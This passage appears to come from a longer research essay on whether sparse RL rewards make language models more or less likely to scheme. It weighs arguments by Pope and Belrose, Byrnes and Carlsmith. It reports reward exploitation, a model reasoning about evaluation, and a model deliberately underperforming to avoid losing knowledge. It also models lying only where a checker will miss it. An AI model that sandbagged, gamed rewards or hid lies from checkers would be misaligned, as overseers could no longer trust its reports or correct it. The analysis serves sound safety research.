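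Such a test could show whether a behaviour disappeared because training dismantled the computation behind it or because the rest of the network no longer uses the result, which may look the same from outside. In the earlier example of a number h that reaches the output through a weight w, let h start at 2 and w at 0.5, and suppose that one other weight sets h directly. The computation then contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to a token's score. If plain gradient descent in small steps reduces that contribution to zero, h² − w² stays constant at 3.75. When w reaches zero, h is still 1.94, or 97% of its original strength, and its gradient is zero, so it shrinks no further. With the starting values swapped, h would reach zero first and w would stay at 1.94. The tokens would be the same in both cases, and the outcome would depend on the sizes of the weights before training, whether the training signal came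 from a text or from a reward.

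## What follows for whether training would create or remove a hidden goal?

A hidden goal needs machinery inside the network that represents the goal and works out when to act on it and when to hide it. Training can build or remove this machinery only through the machinery's effect on the tokens the model writes. An end-of-episode reward carries few bits and assigns credit crudely, so it may be unlikely either to give an honest model a hidden goal or to remove one that is already there.

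### Does gradient descent leave room for a hidden goal?

In *AI is easy to control*, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent would make the plan less likely. They reasoned that the circuits behind the plan take up part of the network, and training could rebuild them into circuits that improve performance. Steven Byrnes quotes the passage in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, and disputes how far it applies.

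Their argument starts from how gradient descent works. Suppose part of a network pushes the output towards a wrong token. Backpropagation calculates how much every weight contributes to the error. A single update then weakens the faulty part, the connections into and out of it, and the response of later layers to it. Nothing shields the part as long as a differentiable path links it to the output. Its past usefulness doesn't protect it, because each update depends almost entirely on the current weights and the current batch. It also wouldn't be protected if removing it would break something else, because the gradient measures only the slope at the current weights and wouldn't reflect that damage. Training would remove the part, breaking the other thing, and then repair the damage.

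A harmful part would survive more easily under a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a whole network and keeps the versions that do better. The part could persist as long as improvements elsewhere outweighed the harm. In practice, gradient descent can also leave a harmful part in place, because training programs often cap the size of an update and make slow progress where the loss is nearly flat. Still, the argument is persuasive for anything that makes the model's predictions worse.

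A scheming model is a harder case because its hidden goal leads it to perform well on the training tasks. The goal is active during training, so the gradient reaches it, but the gradient may well strengthen it. Rebuilding the same circuits for a better use might eventually lower the loss further, but gradient descent moves in that direction only if the first small step already helps. The property that defeats booby traps therefore also weakens Pope and Belrose's argument. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* calls their claim false and warns that training may find an AI that pursues something else and merely went along with the intended target during training.

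Some of the premises are safer for next-token prediction than for reinforcement learning:

| Premise | Next-token prediction on fixed text | End-of-episode reward |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight changes according to its own effect on token probabilities | Holds | Holds |
| Feedback identifies the token where the goal did harm | Holds, if the text differs from the model's choice there | Holds only on average, over many attempts |
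| The model has no influence on its training data | Holds | Fails, because the model writes the attempts |
| The hidden goal makes training performance worse | Doubtful for a model that plays along | Doubtful for a model that plays along |

The third premise matters most for a model that understands its training. If such a model never reveals its goal during training, it never gets a low reward for revealing it. Training on a suitable text could still weaken the goal, but a developer who doesn't know about the goal may not think to supply one.

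Byrnes gives the counterexample that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain doesn't necessarily overwrite it. He guesses that brains adjust desires mainly by temporal-difference learning, which updates a prediction of future reward from later predictions, and that this is much cruder than gradient descent. Reinforcement learning on language models falls in between, because its gradients are exact but its credit assignment is crude. Byrnes's objection is about future AI that learns more like a brain. For AI trained like today's language models, he finds many of Pope and Belrose's claims plausible, along with many of the pessimistic ones.

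### How much do rewards teach a model about what to aim for?

Rewards carry little information, which could be reassuring. The 2025 essay *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* begins by noting that DeepSeek-R1 already has several of the abilities that scheming requires. The model knows a great deal about how developers train AI, can reason for long enough to consider a takeover, and sometimes earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend. Yet the essay reports no traces of scheming in the model's written reasoning in ordinary training environments. The same was true of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose training put no pressure on the reasoning to look harmless.

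The essay estimates that reasoning models learned a few megabytes from rewards, because a few megabytes of a reasoning model's transcripts are enough to teach its pretrained starting model to reason in the same way. That little data could not teach a randomly initialised network what the pretrained model knows. Most of those megabytes concern technique. The essay guesses that R1 was trying as hard as it could to solve maths problems after about 10 of its 10,000 training steps, and spent the other 99.9% of training learning which strategies work. Learning to try hard and use existing knowledge would take a few kilobytes at most.

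Schulman's limit gives even lower figures. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million right-or-wrong marks could carry at most 660 kilobytes of information about the answer key, or 170 kilobytes if every question had a single answer. The first ten training steps could supply at most 640 bytes. The essay's estimates, in megabytes, are larger because they measure transcripts, which include wording unrelated to the reward.

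If rewards add so little information, the model's aims should stay close to those it picked up in pretraining. Human text contains few people who work very hard at maths problems as part of a secret plan, so according to the essay, a pretrained model should give that kind of reasoning a very low probability. The character a model shows in short answers should also carry over to its long reasoning, because the same weights produce both. The essay includes a prediction, made with 80% confidence, that teaching a model to be nice without a scratchpad while scheming with one would take at least 1.5 times as many examples as teaching only the scheming.

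The essay argues that powerful scheming probably needs more consecutive steps than a single pass through the network allows, so the model would have to write some of it down, in text that pretraining still shapes. A reader objected that human-like words may only cover a computation that works nothing like human thought. The author agreed about the computation behind each token but replied that the claim concerns the written reasoning, which seems unlikely to work in a non-human way. The essay's argument seems reasonable for models like R1, but less so for any future model that reasons without writing tokens.

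Because of these arguments, the author lowered their probability of scheming from about 25% to about 15% for the first AIs that can make alignment research ten times faster. The reduction doesn't apply to AIs vastly more capable than people. Carlsmith's estimate was also about 25%, but it was for standard training methods, while the 15% estimate allows for whatever countermeasures developers might use. The author still calls 15% high and supports a ban on developing superintelligence.

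The number of bits is the weakest part of this argument. Singling out a pattern that occurs once in a million attempts takes only 20 bits, and ten training steps can supply far more than that. Even by the essay's account, megabytes of supervision would be enough to produce a human-like schemer. The reassurance therefore has to come from what the rewards favour and from how rarely the pretrained model reasons like a schemer. A pattern that starts in one attempt in a million would turn up about five times in a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, so training would have very little to reinforce. One that starts in 1% of attempts would turn up 53,000 times. Since reinforcement learning is good at eliciting what a model already does occasionally, the starting frequency matters much more than the number of bits.

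### Would training remove a hidden goal that is already there?

The same essay predicts that training wouldn't remove scheming that was already there. Its example is a model that opens its reasoning with a short scheming passage and then solves the problem well. The author is 75% confident that an amount of reinforcement learning like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would leave the scheming in place, even with a mild penalty for long answers, because GRPO explores poorly and training has a lot of slack.

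Carlsmith uses "slack" for how much room training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. He compares low slack to a financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind in generating profits, and high slack to a firm where employees can drink martinis at lunch. He thinks pretraining currently has less slack than reinforcement learning. This fits the difference in feedback, since pretraining penalises every departure from a text's wording, while reinforcement learning penalises only differences in behaviour that change the score.

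One of Carlsmith's main reasons for doubting that scheming would arise is that it takes extra thought. In his example, a network can perform just under 10,000 consecutive steps of computation per input, and deciding to play along takes at least ten of them, or about 0.1%. Training might favour a model that spends those steps on the task. In a reasoning model, the extra thought takes even less away from the task, because a few more tokens in a scratchpad need not displace anything.

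Suppose the developer penalizes length by deducting 0.01 from the reward for every 1,000 tokens. If the scheming passage is 50 tokens long, it lowers an attempt's reward by 0.0005. If the passage also opens 99% of attempts, and half of all attempts succeed, it would take about 100 million episodes for that reduction to equal one standard error of the difference in average reward between attempts with and without the passage. That is nearly 20 times as many episodes as DeepSeek-R1-Zero had.

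On easy questions, though, GRPO could remove the passage much faster. When all 16 attempts are right, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the group's standard deviation makes those tiny differences as large as the usual differences between right and wrong answers. If the attempts typically vary in length by 2,000 tokens, the penalty for the passage's length equals one standard error after about 160,000 such episodes. Whether the prediction holds may therefore depend on the version of the algorithm. Removing the passage also wouldn't prove that the goal had gone, because the model might keep the goal but stop writing it down.

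Training might also change the goal without removing the scheming. Carlsmith points out that once a model performs well for the sake of some later aim, the content of that aim no longer affects its behaviour in training. The aim could then "float around" between scheming goals, much as a phrase drifts when it doesn't affect the reward. This would be bad for a schemer trying to protect a particular goal, but it wouldn't help the developers much, because the model would still be scheming.

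### What does a sparse reward leave open?

A sparse reward also specifies less about the solution. In the earlier example of a 10,000-token solution, being correct accounted for only about 10 of the 5,000 bits of surprisal. Rewarding the right answer doesn't constrain the other 4,990 bits, which include the method, while imitating a written solution trains the model on all 5,000. A developer who knew only that training had succeeded should expect a wider range of methods from a model trained on the reward than from one trained on the text. For a programming task, those methods could include editing the tests.

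Training can reinforce only what the model samples. A search that treated all methods alike would almost never find one that worked, so it would almost never get a reward. Successful reinforcement learning on language models relies on a pretrained model that already tries sensible things, and its ordinary habits determine most of the 4,990 bits that the reward leaves open. The argument that a sparse reward leaves too much open and the argument that it teaches too little to be dangerous both start from the fact that the reward specifies little, but they differ on what the model does with the remaining freedom. Pretrained habits are a weaker guide to that if long training builds up new methods in stages.

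Dense feedback narrows the methods a model can use, but it can leave the model's motive undetermined, because a schemer and an honest model could both write the same demonstration, token for token.

### Can a reward tell honesty from not getting caught?

A reward that depends only on what the model does can penalise lying only when the checker catches it. Suppose a model honestly completes half its tasks and, when it fails, can either admit it or claim success. A completed task earns 1 and an admitted failure earns 0. The checker accepts 10% of false claims, which also earn 1, and the developer subtracts 1 for each false claim it catches.

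| Habit | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always admit failure | 0.50 |
| Always claim success | 0.10 |
| Claim success only where the checker will miss the lie | 0.55 |

With the penalty, indiscriminate lying earns less than honesty, but lying only where the checker will miss it still earns more. A larger penalty would lower only the reward for indiscriminate lying (the middle row). If a model can learn to recognise what the checker misses, training will tend to push it towards the goal of not getting caught, even though the developer meant to teach it not to lie.

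More frequent checks would help if they had different blind spots. Five independent checks that each miss 10% of lies would together miss only one lie in 100,000, while five checks with the same blind spot would still miss 10%. The problem therefore depends more on what the checker can see than on how many bits it returns. A per-token score based only on the text would have the same problem.

The checker can make mistakes, however, as long as the model can't systematically predict them. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always find the habit with the highest reward, particularly if the model rarely tries it.

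In Carlsmith's account, a schemer cares about what happens after the episode ends, so selective lying alone doesn't make a model a schemer. A reward given for the episode doesn't directly reinforce caring about what happens later. Before a model understands its training, training penalises such a goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward now for a later benefit. A model could still acquire longer-term aims as a side effect, especially if developers train it to plan over long periods.

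### Do diverse tasks favour reward-seeking?

Even a weak effect on a habit could matter if many tasks changed it in the same direction. A 2026 post, *Physics of RL*, explores this possibility for reward-seeking, which it loosely defines as habitually reasoning about wanting reward, across many environments, and acting on that reasoning. A reward-seeker need not be a schemer, since it may want reward for its own sake, with no plans for later. But the post treats reward-seeking as necessary for deceptive alignment.

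In its mathematical model, a language model attempts each task by one of two routes. It either thinks about how the task will be graded (the reward-seeking route) or goes straight to the task. Each route has its own success rate, which improves with practice up to the same maximum. If the reward-seeking route succeeds more often, training makes the language model take it more often. Practice on one task can also carry over to others, more so if the tasks are similar.

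On a single task, reward-seeking can win by starting with a higher success rate and becoming common before the direct route catches up, or by starting level and improving faster. Its advantage can add up over many tasks, because a trick for one programming problem may be useless on the next, but asking what the grader wants could help a little on both. In the post's simulations, more diverse tasks made reward-seeking more likely to dominate if it gave an advantage on average and carried over between tasks at least as well as the direct skills did.

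The post also finds that an initially rarer pattern needs more task diversity to win. The boundary is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. A basic policy gradient would produce such a line because it can reinforce a pattern only when the pattern occurs. If the pattern is ten times rarer, the combined push from all the tasks has to be ten times stronger to make it common before the direct skills catch up. With full transfer, this takes ten times as many kinds of task. If 20 kinds are enough for a pattern that initially appears in one attempt in 1,000, a pattern that appears in one in 10,000 needs 200.

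This seriously challenges the kilobytes argument. If every task rewards the same general habit, the few bits from rewards don't have to be spread over thousands of separate lessons. However, the post warns against taking its details too seriously. It treats reward-seeking as all or nothing and assumes that direct skills don't help a reward-seeker. At the time of writing, nobody had tested the equations on trained models. A reader added that arithmetic also carries over between tasks. Diverse training could therefore strengthen ordinary general skills just as much as thoughts about the grader.

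The result depends most on the assumption that thinking about the grader helps. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues that it mostly doesn't, because current models can't easily guess how developers will grade them, so learning the right kind of effort directly is more efficient. It also predicts, with 90% confidence, that asking a model to think about the process behind its fine-tuning data won't make it learn from that data any faster. But the author expects things to be worse if models know much more about what training rewards. Developers may be teaching models this by reusing similar graders across many tasks.

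### Does it matter that scheming goals are so numerous?

Carlsmith's counting argument is a more general reason to expect scheming. An honest model needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because doing well now could help it gain the power to pursue that goal later. If many more scheming goals than honest ones would earn high reward, training might be more likely to produce a schemer.

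Pope and Belrose reject this counting argument in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They show that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't generalise. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples and generalised to new sums. There are 100 million possible pairs, so almost every function that fits the examples gives wrong answers everywhere else.

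Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks that fit their training data but fail elsewhere, by rewarding failure on held-out data. These networks were usually close in weight space to ones that generalize well. In the researchers' example, the bad networks had test accuracy below 53%, where guessing would give 50%, while ordinary training reached 98.5%. The network that gradient descent finds is evidently not a random choice from all those that fit the training data.

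In the addition example, each sum carries at most 14.3 bits, so the 992 training examples supplied about 14,000 bits, while a table of all 100 million answers would take 1.4 billion. Training provided about one bit in 100,000, and the network's built-in biases supplied the rest. Sparse feedback therefore doesn't by itself produce a random result, but it does make the result depend heavily on those biases. We can't tell from networks' bias toward real addition over nonsense whether they are biased toward honesty over scheming, because both are orderly ways of doing well on every training task.

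For a pretrained language model, the number of possible goals matters only through their combined probability. Suppose the model reasons from an honest motive in 999 attempts out of 1,000 and from a scheming motive in the other one. If both kinds of attempt succeed equally often, then on average, reinforcement learning leaves those odds unchanged, whether the 1-in-1,000 probability belongs to a single scheming goal or is spread over a million. If scheming attempts succeed slightly more often, the odds shift towards scheming. If the extra reasoning makes them succeed less often, the odds shift towards honesty.

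AI Optimists go further and argue that a model has no goal separate from its behaviour, only heuristics that people may choose to describe as a goal. If that is right, counting goals makes little sense. A similar practical worry remains, though, because a model's heuristics could still produce good behaviour in training and harmful behaviour when the situation looks different.

Carlsmith agrees that selection pressure can outweigh the count, and gives this as one of his main reasons for comfort. Slack reduces that pressure. If training has a lot of slack, it may not eliminate a schemer that earns slightly less reward because of its scheming, but it also wouldn't eliminate an honest model that earns slightly less because of its honesty. He leans towards preferring less slack, because it makes the outcome easier to predict, and warns that relying on slack to produce good goals seems like wishful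 thinking. However, a low-slack process with a flawed reward would predictably lead to a bad outcome.

### What have trained models done?

DeepSeek-R1's known misbehaviour in training was modest. It would give a final answer even when it had no basis for one, presumably because a guess sometimes earned a reward. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* adds that OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reportedly exploited their rewards in ways that looked worse. But it describes even these models as strongly driven to solve the task, with little sign of plans for later.

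A researcher who had worked on a 2025 paper about training models not to scheme disagreed in the comments. The paper included an experimental OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning for capabilities. According to the researcher, this model reasoned at great length, in many environments, about what its reward might be. Evaluation awareness, meaning reasoning that the task might be a test, reportedly rose from 2% to 20.6% over the training run. The reasoning also became harder to read.

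The essay's author replied that the examples came from environments that tempted the model to break rules, and narrowed the original claim to regular training environments. The researcher answered that developers would have used those environments for alignment training if they had applied the method in production. Another test gave the model no role or goal. The model found documentation indicating that performing too well would block its deployment and cause some of its knowledge to be removed, and it sometimes underperformed. The author counts results like this among the strongest evidence for scheming so far, but expects the deception to be less common when the opportunity is less obvious.

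Reasoning about the reward in a test designed to tempt a model is weaker evidence than the same reasoning during an ordinary maths problem would be. But the OpenAI results do show that heavy reinforcement learning can go together with far more thought about evaluation, even though R1's clean transcripts might have suggested otherwise. The paper made no general claims about what happens in OpenAI's own capability training, but that isn't evidence that nothing happens there.

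The researcher explained R1's good behaviour differently. On this view, a model can be aware of evaluation and seek reward without scheming, as long as it has no covert long-term goal. The researcher thought models don't have such goals yet because developers have rarely trained them on long tasks. If that is correct, the danger will grow as episodes get longer.

None of these observations isolates the effect of feedback density. The models differ in their pretraining, their tasks and the amount of reinforcement learning they received, and nobody compared the same model under sparse and dense feedback. Even a clear trend across models would be hard to interpret, because longer episodes both lower the number of bits of feedback per token and train the model to plan further ahead.
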